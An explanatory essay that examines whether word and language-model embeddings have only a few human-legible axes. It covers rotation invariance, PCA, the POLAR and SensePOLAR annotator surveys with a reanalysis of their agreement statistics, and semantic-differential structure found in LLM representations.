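# Do dense neural representations have only a few human-legible axes? What annotator agreement shows

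## What is an axis of a dense representation, and how is agreement about it measured?

A dense representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word, a sentence, an image or some other input. The numbers are coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number, and training places inputs of similar meaning or use near one another. Translation systems, search engines and language models all use embeddings. The simplest kind are word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give their usual length as 50 to 1,000 numbers and remark that these dimensions "don't have a clear interpretation".

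An axis is a line through the representation space along which inputs can be ordered. If small things sit at one end and large things at the other, a person might name the axis "size". An axis is legible when several people, working independently, agree on its meaning more often than they would by chance. In *The POLAR Framework*, Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) had three annotators pick the dimensions that best described a word. They found that the annotators mostly agreed on two or three per word, and called judgement beyond those "very subjective". Whether that is right depends a good deal on which axes people are shown and what counts as agreement.

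### One word vector

GloVe is a set of word embeddings that Stanford researchers computed in 2014 from counts of how often words occur near each other. It is still used, partly in interpretability research. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained it on newer text in *A New Pair of GloVes*, partly because the 2014 version had no vector for "covid". GloVe Explorer's *Word Embeddings, from scratch* lists the 50 numbers that the 2014 version gives for "king", which begin 0.505, 0.686, −0.595. None is labeled as royalty or maleness. The largest in absolute value are the 26th (−2.223) and the 31st (1.993).

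A University of Massachusetts page, *Word embedding demo*, shows the vector for "themselves" from the same collection. Its two largest numbers in magnitude, 3.05 in the 31st position and −1.29 in the 26th, have the same positions and signs as those in the vector for "king", so these coordinates seem unlikely to record anything specific to kings.

Codes of this kind are distributed representations. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted them with local representations, which give each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. This helps a network generalise. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the chimpanzee pattern, its predictions about gorillas also change, because the two patterns overlap. The drawback is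 that nobody can point to a single number that stores the fact.

### Why the coordinates need not mean anything

Word2vec, the other classic word-embedding method, starts by giving every word a random vector. For each word in a text, training then raises the dot product of its vector with those of nearby words and lowers the dot product with those of randomly drawn words. (A dot product is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching coordinates.) In Jurafsky and Martin's equations, the vectors enter the training objective only through these dot products, so the objective never uses any coordinate on its own.

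The coordinates can therefore be rotated without changing the dot products. Take two words with the vectors a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 3). Their dot product is 3×1 + 1×3 = 6. If we rotate the whole space by 45 degrees, the vectors become (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 1.41). Every coordinate has changed, but the dot product is still 8 − 2 = 6, so the relation between the words is the same. Someone reading the coordinates, though, would see the words as opposites on both axes before the rotation, and as identical on one axis and different only on the other afterwards.

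*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) works out how much word vectors can change without affecting how well the model fits. Word2vec and GloVe both learn two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for the word as context, and these vectors affect the fit only through products between the two kinds. Rotating both kinds together therefore leaves the fit unchanged, and in 300 dimensions such a rotation has 44,850 independent angles. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving it in every context vector also leaves the fit unchanged. But this stretching changes a and b from (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (6, 1) and (2, 3), which raises their cosine (the dot product divided by both lengths, the usual measure of similarity) from 0.60 to 0.68. The training objective therefore doesn't fully determine the coordinates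 or even the similarities.

In practice, each training run produces embeddings with a different orientation. *Word Embeddings* (2020) explains that this is why studies of embedding stability across runs use quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as cosines. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction models that use embeddings as inputs, and recommends interpreting structural relationships instead of coordinate values.

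The advice is sound, but following it doesn't reveal what a representation means. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog whose representation is closer to a cow's than to a car's. That could be because dogs and cows are alive, because they are natural, or because of their size or shape. The similarity alone doesn't show which property is responsible, so naming one requires an axis.

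### How arbitrary are they in real networks?

The rotation argument applies only where nothing in the network acts on coordinates one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis (a set of coordinate axes) "privileged" if something in the architecture breaks the symmetry and makes features more likely, though not certain, to line up with the coordinates. Most later work uses this distinction. For example, a common step in neural networks sets every negative number to zero. It leaves (3, 1) unchanged but turns the rotated version, (2.83, −1.41), into (2.83, 0), so the rotation changes what the network computes. The neurons of image networks and of the feed-forward layers in language models form privileged bases. Word embeddings do not have a privileged basis, and neither does the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to.

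Practice is a little messier. A rotation of the residual stream can disappear into the neighbouring weights, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes, yet some preference for the coordinates emerges anyway, and the usual suspect is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately. (GloVe's training algorithm, AdaGrad, does the same, so the symmetry may be slightly broken there too.)

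The preference is small, which matters to anyone hoping to read the coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared transformers with the same architecture and different random starts, among them nine versions of the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m, and found that their residual-stream bases differ, to a first approximation, by a random rotation. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for structure that this approximation misses. They fed 627 sentences to 12 language models, matched each coordinate of one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 when they rotated one of the models at random and repeated the matching. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs, so it is real,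 but the best rotation they could find did far better than the original coordinates.

De Varda and colleagues also distinguish the claim that an axis recurs from one model to the next from the claim that it has a meaning people have a word for. They tested the second claim against grammatical judgements and human ratings of words, such as pleasantness. Again, the original coordinates scored slightly higher than random ones (by 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the property) and much lower than the best rotation. Earlier work they cite found that the original coordinates of image networks were much closer to the optimum, so results about words may not carry over to images.

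### The axes that annotators see

Since a network's own coordinates are such poor candidates, most studies show people something else. The most common alternative comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which works like this:

1. Average all the vectors and subtract the average from each one, so that the cloud of points centres on zero.
2. Find the line through zero along which the points spread out most, that is, along which their positions have the greatest variance. This is the first component.
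3. Among the lines perpendicular to it, find the one with the most remaining spread. Continue until the dimensions run out.
4. Record where each input falls on each line.

For a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 3), the average is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first component is the diagonal through those two points, and the words lie 1.41 on either side of zero. PCA on the rotated vectors finds the same line with the same positions, so the components can be compared even when raw coordinates cannot. Musil (2019), in *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, trained the same translation network from three random starts and each time found the same pattern of correlations between components and parts of speech, apart from the direction of an axis, which is arbitrary. Stretching, however, changes the variances and can reorder the components.

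PCA is one way to rotate the space, and another is to choose the rotation specifically for readability. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a method that looks for the rotation in which each word, or each axis, has only a few large values. Rotation is attractive because it discards no information.

It does not create any either. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) scores an axis by whether similar words have similar values on it. For every pair of words, it multiplies their two values on the axis by their overall similarity, then adds up the results. The total over all axes is the same under every rotation. With a and b scaled to length one, the two original axes score 1.36 each. After the 45-degree turn they score 2.56 and 0.16, and the sum is still 2.72. Picking axes one after another to get the highest score gives the axes of the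 singular value decomposition (SVD), which is similar to PCA but does not subtract the average. The score involves no human readers, so it is limited evidence about legibility. Still, it suggests that when a list has a few readable axes at the top and a long unreadable tail, this is partly because the chosen axes concentrate structure at the top.

A polar axis gets its meaning from a pair of opposite words. Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot", for example, gives the hot–cold axis. Rotating the space changes the axis's coordinates, but it still joins the same two words, so its name still applies. Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 pairs of opposites on vectors of 300 numbers. For each word, they solved for a combination of all the pair directions that adds up to the word's vector, rather than measuring the word against each pair separately. A word's value on hot–cold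 therefore depends on which other pairs are in the list.

Another option is to learn a much larger set of axes, of which each input uses only a few. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues turned GloVe vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, 91% of them zeros. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a dense vector as a sum of a few learned features, now do something similar for language models.

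Someone has to work out what a PCA axis or a learned feature means. A polar axis already has a name, so the annotator only judges whether the axis suits the word.

### Two meanings of "top dimension"

A study's "top" dimensions may be the highest by salience rank or by variance rank. Salience rank is the order of the axes for one input, by the size of that input's value on each. Variance rank is their order for a set of inputs, by how much the inputs differ along each.

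Ranking axes by salience and by variance can give opposite results, as the rotated pair (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 1.41) shows. The first axis has the larger value for each word, so it ranks first by salience. But that value is the same for both words, so the axis has zero variance and ranks last by variance. The words differ only on the second axis. The 31st GloVe coordinate, which is large and positive for both "king" and "themselves", could be a similar case, but we would need to check the whole vocabulary to tell.

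Mathew and colleagues ranked axes by salience to choose which ones to show annotators for a given word, and they offered variance as one way to shorten the list of 1,468 pairs. Faruqui and colleagues chose the axes for their human test by variance. Findings about axes ranked one way don't settle questions about axes ranked the other way. If people agree on only two axes for each word, but those axes are different for "Alaska", "phone" and "run", then hundreds of axes may be legible across the vocabulary. People might also read the three highest-variance axes easily, even though most words have their largest values on other axes.

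An axis that ranks high in variance is not necessarily useful. Jurafsky, in *Vector Semantics*, mentions experiments on SVD-based embeddings in which dropping the top dimension, or even the top 50, improved results.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement: the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people who guess also agree some of the time, and how often depends on the labels. Kappa corrects for this:

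kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below that.

Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 axes is relevant to a word, and agree on 80. If both use "relevant" and "irrelevant" equally often, chance agreement is 0.5×0.5 + 0.5×0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. If both answer "relevant" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9×0.9 + 0.1×0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82)/0.18 = −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The lower score is reasonable because, with those label rates, the annotators never agreed that an axis was irrelevant. They must have both accepted the same 80 axes, and each must have rejected 10 that the other accepted.

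Several coefficients correct agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two annotators and pools their rates. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing answers, and on a graded scale it can treat a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. All three depend on how common each label is, so two tasks with a kappa of 0.4 may not have equally good agreement.

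### Agreement, alignment and faithfulness

Annotators can agree with one another without agreeing with the model's ranking of the axes. For example, three people may all pick hot–cold as the best axis for "Alaska" when it ranks fortieth in the word's vector. Agreement with the model's ranking is better called alignment.

Published work has confused agreement between judges with their accuracy at identifying the model's answer. Faruqui and colleagues used an intrusion test, in which a judge sees four words from the top of an axis and one that doesn't belong, and has to pick out the intruder. Three judges found it 57% of the time on dense vectors and 71% on sparse ones, where guessing would give 20%. These figures measure accuracy, since the model's ranking determines the right answer, but the paper describes the increase as a rise in inter-annotator agreement. The actual agreement figures,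 in the same table, rose much less, from 70% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

The reported kappa of 0.40 probably measures whether judges were right and wrong on the same items, rather than whether they picked the same one of five words. Two judges who both missed the intruder but picked different words would then count as agreeing. If kappa measured agreement on the word itself, chance agreement would be around 20%, and the observed agreement of 70% would give a kappa of about 0.6. A kappa of 0.40 requires chance agreement of 50%, which is roughly the result of scoring each answer only as right or wrong (0.57² + 0.43² = 0.51).

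Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not people agree on the explanation. A direction in a news classifier's vectors might separate religious articles from atheist ones, and every annotator might call it "faith", but the classifier might still base its decisions on something else, such as the name of a frequent contributor. Adding annotators won't reveal this. To find out, one has to change the value along the axis and see whether the output changes. Hinton and colleagues gave an early version of this warning about networks that a researcher wires by hand with one unit per concept. They wrote that it is easy to feel one understands such a network, but if its behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting units, "this understanding can often be illusory".

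## Where does the claim of two or three shared dimensions come from, and do its numbers support it?

The claim of two or three shared dimensions comes from people's answers to a survey that Mathew and colleagues ran to check their tool, POLAR. POLAR rewrites each vector in a set of finished word embeddings as scores on scales between opposites, such as hot–cold or soft–hard, a format also used in a psychology questionnaire method. It works on any set of word embeddings and needs no retraining. Mathew and colleagues wanted to know whether the scales with the highest scores for a word are the ones people would choose.

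### How POLAR scores a word

POLAR represents a word's vector of 300 numbers as a weighted sum of 1,468 difference vectors, one for each pair of opposites. It ranks the pairs by the absolute size of their weights. The sign of each weight shows which opposite the word leans towards.

If the rows of a matrix *a* are the difference vectors and *x* is the word's vector, POLAR solves *a*ᵀ*p* = *x* for the weights *p*. There are infinitely many solutions because there are 1,468 unknowns and 300 equations. POLAR uses the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse to choose the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

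That choice affects the ranking. Suppose a word's vector is (3, 1), with hot–cold pointing along the first coordinate and big–small along the second. The weights are 3 and 1, so hot–cold ranks first. If warm–cool is added to the list and points in exactly the same direction as hot–cold, the weights of those two pairs must sum to 3, and the sum of squares is smallest when each is 1.5. With four such temperature pairs, each gets 0.75, and big–small, still at 1, ranks first. Temperature ranks lower only because more pairs on the list describe it, since the word's vector hasn't changed.

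Real lists do contain near-duplicates. In *SensePOLAR*, Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) extended the method to newer embeddings and took their opposites from WordNet, a dictionary database. They found five separate wet–dry pairs there and suggested pruning or merging such pairs. So a pair's salience rank (its place in the order for one word) depends partly on how many similar pairs the list contains.

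The rewriting loses nothing as long as the directions span the whole space, because the weighted directions still add up to the original vector. Classifiers should therefore do about as well on the new scores as on the old numbers, and both papers report that they do. That result is useful to anyone who wants to deploy the method, but it isn't evidence that people can read the scores, for which we need the survey.

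### The survey

Mathew and colleagues computed POLAR scores for 100 words from their GloVe vectors. For each word, they showed three annotators ten options, which were the five pairs with the highest absolute scores and five random pairs from the lower half of the ranking. Each annotator had to choose exactly five options that best described the word. The number of votes each option received, from zero to three, gave a human ranking.

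The main result is how often the top *k* options in the human ranking were all among POLAR's five. The table also gives the figures Engler and colleagues got when they repeated the study.

| Top *k* | POLAR | SensePOLAR | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.558 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.312 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.187 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.004 |

The chance column follows from the set-up. Half of the ten options are POLAR's, so a random first choice is one of them with probability 5/10. If it is, four of the remaining nine are POLAR's, so the first two choices both match with probability 5/10 × 4/9 = 0.22, and so on. (The last value is 1 in 252, or 0.004, though Mathew and colleagues print 0.005.)

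They also report that the annotators had 2.4 options per word in common on average. They based their conclusion on these figures.

The table reports alignment with POLAR, and only the value of 2.4 is direct evidence about legibility. Both seem at first to support the conclusion, because alignment drops steeply after *k* = 2 and 2.4 lies between two and three.

### The repeat on BERT

Unlike GloVe, the language model BERT gives a word a different vector in each context. Engler and colleagues adapted POLAR to BERT by using scales that run between opposite senses instead of opposite words. To get a vector for each sense, they ran WordNet's example sentences for it through BERT and averaged the word's vectors. They then subtracted the vectors of opposite senses from each other, applied the same pseudo-inverse and subtracted the average word's scores. This gave them 1,763 scales for vectors of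 768 numbers.

The ranking changes with context. The left–right scale for direction ranks first in "he went to the right" but 38th in "his argument is right", where the wrong–right scale for correctness ranks first.

Their survey copied the earlier format, in which three annotators each chose five of ten options. They describe the score the other way round, as the probability that the tool's top *k* options are also among the five with the most votes. The values expected by chance are the same for both versions, and at *k* = 5 both refer to the same event.

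It is unclear how many words they tested. They report selecting "15 common English nouns, verbs and adjectives", which could mean 15 words in all or 15 of each kind, making 45. Brown and Heathers (2016) offer a way to check, which is to test whether a reported average is arithmetically possible for the stated sample size. With 15 words, the nearest shares to 0.876 are 13/15 = 0.867 and 14/15 = 0.933. With 45, they are 39/45 = 0.867 and 40/45 = 0.889. None of these matches, so 0.876 isn't a simple share of words on either reading.

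The original survey's figures fail the same check. A share of 100 words needs at most two decimals, but 0.876, 0.667, 0.222 and 0.086 have three, and 0.222 isn't a share of the 300 word–annotator combinations either. The figures could still be correct, since averaging over tied votes, for example, would produce fractions of a word. But readers can't reconstruct the calculation from the description.

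Engler and colleagues write that agreement for the top two is around 65%, but their table lists 0.558. The 65% may be the success rate for the second choice alone, since 0.558 divided by 0.876 is 0.64. The first entry is 0.876 in both papers, although they used different models and different annotators. That may well be a coincidence, but until someone checks it against the raw answers, the second 0.876 adds only a little evidence to the first.

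Engler and colleagues ran another small experiment that is easier to interpret. They showed annotators an ambiguous word's scores on its top ten scales and asked which of two senses the word had. The answer was right in around 95% of the examples, against 50% for guessing, and the annotators agreed with each other about 78% of the time. If each annotator had independently been right 95% of the time, any two would have agreed about 90% of the time. The lower agreement would make sense if 95% is the accuracy of a majority vote of three. Any two annotators who are each independently right 87% of the time agree on 78% of the items, and a majority of three such annotators is right on 96%. The ten scales together evidently helped people identify the sense, but the examples were hand-picked, and the experiment doesn't show which of the scales helped.

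### The percentages had to fall

Much of the drop from 0.876 to 0.086 is built into the measure, so the drop alone doesn't show that agreement collapses after the first few choices. A word counts at *k* = 3 only if all three of its top choices are POLAR's, so a word that fails at *k* = 2 also fails at 3, 4 and 5, and the scores cannot rise as *k* grows. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 88% of the time gives five heads in a row only 53% of the time, even though the chance of heads is the same on every toss. The scores also fall because annotators have fewer POLAR options left after each one they pick.

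We can undo both effects. Dividing each entry by the one before it gives the success rate of each further choice, among the words that matched up to that point. Comparing the odds of success with the chance odds then allows for the shrinking supply. At the first choice the odds are about 7 to 1, where chance gives 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 7. (Neither paper does this division, and the calculations in the rest of the discussion are likewise not theirs.)

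| Choice | POLAR | Chance | Odds ratio | SensePOLAR | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.88 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 0.88 | 7.1 |
| 2nd | 0.76 | 0.44 | 4.0 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| 3rd | 0.63 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 2.1 |
| 4th | 0.53 | 0.29 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 3.7 |
| 5th | 0.39 | 0.17 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 4.9 |

The first choice stands out. After it, the POLAR odds ratios stay at roughly 3 to 4, with no sharp drop after the second or third choice. The SensePOLAR odds ratios rise at the end.

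The original table reveals little about rank. Consider a hypothetical survey in which all five POLAR options suit the word equally well. A ranking is built by drawing options one at a time, and each remaining POLAR option is 3.5 times as likely to come next as each remaining random one. The entries for *k* = 1 to 5 would then be 0.78, 0.57, 0.39, 0.23 and 0.09. The last three are within about 0.03 of what Mathew and colleagues found, even though no POLAR option is better than another.

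Adding the five entries in a column gives the average number of choices, counting from the top, before the first one that isn't POLAR's. This average is 2.3 for POLAR, 2.0 for SensePOLAR, and 0.8 for random choices. In the imaginary survey, where all five options are equally good, it is 2.1. Someone could see from such a table that people follow POLAR for about two choices and conclude that two dimensions are legible, even though the true number in that survey is five.

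The stepwise rates have a flaw of their own, which works in the opposite direction. Each later step includes only the words that passed all the earlier ones, and POLAR's list was probably unusually good for those words. Suppose that annotators always choose POLAR's options for 40 of the words and choose at random for the other 60. The stepwise rates are then 0.70, 0.76, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.97. They rise even though the fit doesn't improve with rank for any word. In the real data, a mixture like this could hide a decline in fit.

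The samples are also small. The fifth POLAR step is based on the roughly 22 words remaining at that point, and its odds ratio ranges from about 2 to about 5 within one standard error. The 4.9 for SensePOLAR is based on about three words if the survey had 15, or eight if it had 45. The published tables are compatible either with legibility falling with rank or with it staying flat after the first choice.

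### How much agreement is 2.4?

If two people each choose five of ten options at random, each of one person's choices has a 50% chance of being among the other's, so they share 2.5 on average. They share two or three 79% of the time (200 of the 252 possible combinations). Agreement on two or three out of five is therefore what we would expect from random choices.

Three people choosing at random would all pick a given option with probability 1/8, so they would have 1.25 options in common on average, fewer than two people would. The paper doesn't specify whether 2.4 is the average overlap between two annotators or the number of options that all three chose. This matters because 2.4 is nearly twice the chance level only in the second case.

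Start with the overlap of two. If they share *m* options, there are also *m* options that neither chose, because both chose exactly five of ten. They therefore made the same decision on 2*m* of the ten. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, set out how to correct this kind of data for chance when annotators tick several options, counting joint omissions as agreement. They compare several ways to estimate chance agreement, which usually give different results. Here they all give 0.5, since every annotator had to tick exactly half of the options. Kappa, the chance-corrected agreement, is then

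kappa = (0.2*m* − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4*m* − 1

For *m* = 2.4 this is −0.04. On this reading, the annotators agreed slightly less than they would have by picking at random, and there would be no evidence that they shared any dimensions.

That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. Two annotators from the same pool share 2.5 options on average if every option is equally popular, and more if they have preferences in common. For instance, if half of the options are each chosen 70% of the time and the other half 30%, two annotators share 2.9. The annotators' first choice was one of POLAR's in 88% of cases, so they clearly had preferences in common. The 2.4 more likely counts the options that all three annotators chose, which would make it almost twice the chance level.

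Kappa on that reading depends on how often all three annotators rejected an option, which the paper doesn't report. If they unanimously rejected as many options as they unanimously chose, 2.4 of each, the other 5.2 were split. All pairs of annotators agree on a unanimous option and one pair in three agrees on a split one, so the observed agreement is (4.8 + 5.2/3)/10 = 0.65, and kappa is about 0.3. With other numbers of joint rejections, kappa could be anywhere from just below 0 to 0.48. A kappa of 0.3 is modest but above chance, so the paper's claim that people share some dimensions would be right in that case.

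It still wouldn't follow that they share two or three and differ on the rest.

### Five choices and three votes

Every annotator had to choose five options, even if fewer fitted. Suppose that only two suit a word, and that all three annotators choose those two and then pick three more at random from the remaining eight. On average, all three will have 2.42 options in common, almost exactly the reported 2.4. Mathew and colleagues also describe agreement on two options followed by differences, but here the annotators would differ because the instructions forced them to guess, which would tell us little about how subjective meaning is.

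Suppose instead that five of the ten options suit the word equally well, and that an annotator chooses each of them 78% of the time. The average number that all three annotators choose is again 2.4. In this case people share five dimensions, though imperfectly, and their choices don't divide into some they agree on and others that reflect personal taste. The average alone can't distinguish the two cases. Letting people choose as many options as they liked would have helped, because in the first case they would stop at two.

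The format of a task can change agreement substantially even when the material stays the same. In Yung and Demberg's *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024), crowd workers inserted a word such as "because" to show how the two text passages in each of about 6,500 pairs were connected. In an earlier round, workers had typed their own connective and then narrowed down its sense. When workers instead chose from a fixed list of 28, the share who gave the most common answer fell from 0.508 to 0.404, and the number of different answers per item rose from 4.3 to 6.3.

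That study constrained annotators with a fixed list rather than a fixed number of choices, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to POLAR. Yung and Demberg argue that the list reminded people of rarer readings that were also valid, and that agreement was higher without it partly because people habitually fell back on common answers. A list of ten opposites may work similarly. Someone who would never have thought of describing music by its wholeness might decide that it fits after seeing it listed. The effect of format on agreement is well documented more generally. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, includes the wording of the task, the interface and the fineness of the scale among the causes of disagreement.

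Ties in the voting create another difficulty. Three annotators choose five options each, which makes 15 votes in total, and no option can get more than three. A typical result might be 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Two options tie for first place and three tie for third, so the annotators have no clear fourth choice. With 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, five options tie for the four remaining places in the top five, so even membership of the top five depends on how one breaks the tie. Engler and colleagues give no rule for ties.

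The handling of ties could affect the strongest number in the table. If a script listed POLAR's options first and broke ties in that order, every tie would go to POLAR, and annotators who chose at random would appear to put a POLAR option first about 70% of the time instead of 50%. There is no sign that this happened, but even in that worst case, the reported 0.876 is nearly four standard errors above 0.70 for 100 words. So the finding that people's favourite option tends to be one of POLAR's would still hold. The order of the choices after the first is much less certain, because most of the ties are there.

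### Five scales out of 1,468

Annotators saw only the top five pairs and a random handful from the lower half, and none of the pairs ranked 6th to 734th. So "the rest", on which their judgement was supposedly subjective, amounts to two or three scales per word. The hundreds of untested pairs might include hot–cold for "Alaska", if near-duplicates had pushed it down the list.

The comparison was also fairly easy, because a random pair from the lower half will often have nothing to do with the word. Menzner and Leidner describe how irrelevant options can inflate raw agreement. In their example, people may disagree about whether an ambiguous drawing shows a duck or a rabbit, but they will all agree that it doesn't show any of the other animals on the list. Requiring everyone to tick five of ten options prevents the crudest form of this inflation. Still, some of the agreement in the POLAR survey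 is only that the random pairs don't fit, and annotators who had to choose five of POLAR's own top ten would probably agree less.

Some of the top scales also come close to repeating the word. Engler and colleagues illustrate their method with the top five scales for several words in context. For "music", these include the obvious musical–unmusical and harmonic–non-harmonic, but also the puzzling atomism–holism. For "run", three of the five scales have "run" or "running" at one end. A word's vector is naturally close to the vectors of its other forms, and an annotator can match them by spelling alone. If the survey words behaved like these illustrations, some of the first choice's success comes from such matches. The survey would be worth repeating without scales that contain a form of the word.

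The salience ranks in both surveys are for scales taken from a list of opposites. Neither survey tested the network's own coordinates or axes derived from its data. When annotators reject a highly ranked scale, the problem may therefore be the scale rather than the representation. Subtracting "cold" from "hot" is only one way to look for temperature in a set of vectors, and not the best one. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) compared axes built from a few opposite words with axes fitted to people's ratings, using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. The fitted axes matched human ratings of various properties clearly better. A property can thus be present in the vectors and readable to people even when the difference between two opposites captures it poorly.

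The annotators' existing answers could settle whether legibility really falls from the first of POLAR's scales to the fifth. For each rank, we would need the share of annotators who chose the scale that POLAR put at that rank. These shares need no tie-breaking, and every word counts at every rank. Neither paper reports them, and the code page that Mathew and colleagues published covers the software and the embeddings but doesn't mention the annotators' answers.

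## Do the directions of greatest variance match meanings that people share?

POLAR's scales between opposites come from the semantic differential, a questionnaire method that Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum set out in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). Respondents rate words such as "tornado" or "peace" on dozens of scales, including soft–hard, kind–cruel and fast–slow. Many of these scales are correlated. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. A few components can therefore replace most of the scales, and researchers repeatedly found the same three in studies of some 30 language communities: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). This is the best independent reason to expect a few widely shared axes in a representation that a network learns from human text.

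Evaluation is the most dependable of the three factors. In a thesis, Wozniak grouped raters by how open or closed their belief systems were and separately analysed each group's ratings on 40 scales. All three groups had an evaluation factor. Potency and activity appeared as separate factors only in the middle group, while the open and closed groups had factors that Wozniak called dynamism, predictability and "sensory-ennui".

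The three factors also describe average ratings, which can be stable even when individuals agree poorly. If any two people's ratings of the same words on a scale correlated at only 0.2, the averages of two separate groups of 24 people would still correlate at 0.86, because most of the individual differences cancel out. So the factors describe what a population associates with a word, but not how often two annotators would give the same answer.

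### The same scales in a model's word vectors

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in language models. Their human data came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, averaging 24 ratings per word on each scale. They analysed 301 words and 28 scales. They took the vectors mainly from three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, using the embedding matrix, a table that gives each word a fixed vector before the model's layers process it.

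To build an axis such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of opposites with roughly that meaning, scaled each pair's difference vector to length one and averaged the ten vectors. A word's score is the cosine between its vector and the axis. Unlike a POLAR score, this score doesn't depend on which other scales are on the list.

The scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The relations between scales were also similar in the survey and the model. For each pair of scales, Kozlowski and colleagues calculated one correlation from the survey and another from the scores in the 12-billion-parameter model. Across all pairs, these two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82. The cosines between the axes, which don't depend on which words are scored, correlated with the survey correlations at 0.76.

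They then applied PCA to the table of 301 words by 28 scores. The first three components explained between 40 and 55% of the variance. If the scales were unrelated, each component would explain 3.6%, and three together would explain 11%. Chance correlations in a sample of 301 words would raise the total for three to about 17%, which is still far below the observed share.

The components' meanings are less clear than their shares of variance. The first is evaluation in all three models, with bad–good as its strongest scale. The third is roughly activity. The second should be potency, but its strongest scales are blank–colorful and bland–savory, and Kozlowski and colleagues call it "vibrancy". Even the second component of the human ratings was hard to name. Its strongest scales, passive–active and slow–fast, suggest activity, but its most extreme words, "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and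 "army", suggest power. The researchers chose these names themselves after looking at the scales and words. They did not ask annotators to name the components independently, as a test of legibility would require.

They also tried whitening, which rescales a space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. The directions can then no longer be ranked by variance. Some researchers whiten a model's vectors to make it easier to change one property without affecting others. Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, so the unequal variances seem to reflect some of the meaning people share. But whitening also magnifies a great many directions along which words hardly differ, and noise in those directions could have caused the drop, so the top few directions aren't necessarily responsible.

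### Hidden layers

A fixed table of word vectors is only a model's starting point. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the analysis in the middle of the network. They gave 3-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a word, and averaged the activations at one layer into a vector for that word. This time they used 360 words and 32 scales. Correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to over 0.8, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

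The first three components explained over 70% of the variance in the words' scores. But when Kozlowski and Boutyline applied PCA to the 32 axis vectors themselves, the first three components explained just over 45% of the variance in the small model and just over 33% in the large one. If the axes were unrelated, the first three components would explain about 9%.

The two kinds of figure differ because the words don't spread out equally in all directions. For example, the axes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.36. If words vary equally along all three coordinates, their scores on the two axes also correlate at 0.36. If the variance along the first coordinate is nine times as large as along each of the others, the correlation rises to 0.84, even though the axes are the same. The 70% therefore depends on both the arrangement of the axes and the spread of the words, while the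 45% and 33% depend only on the axes. By that stricter measure, more than half of the variation among the scales lies outside the top three components, rising to about two thirds in the larger model.

Only the first component matched its human counterpart one to one, and it was again evaluation. The second and third did not line up reliably with the second and third components of the survey. Taken together, though, the model's three components span much the same three-dimensional subspace as the survey's. Kozlowski and Boutyline showed this with canonical correlation analysis, which rotates the axes within each subspace to find the best match between them. The correlations were high in all three dimensions. (Because the method searches for the best match, even two unrelated subspaces would give a first correlation of around 0.45 with 32 scales.)

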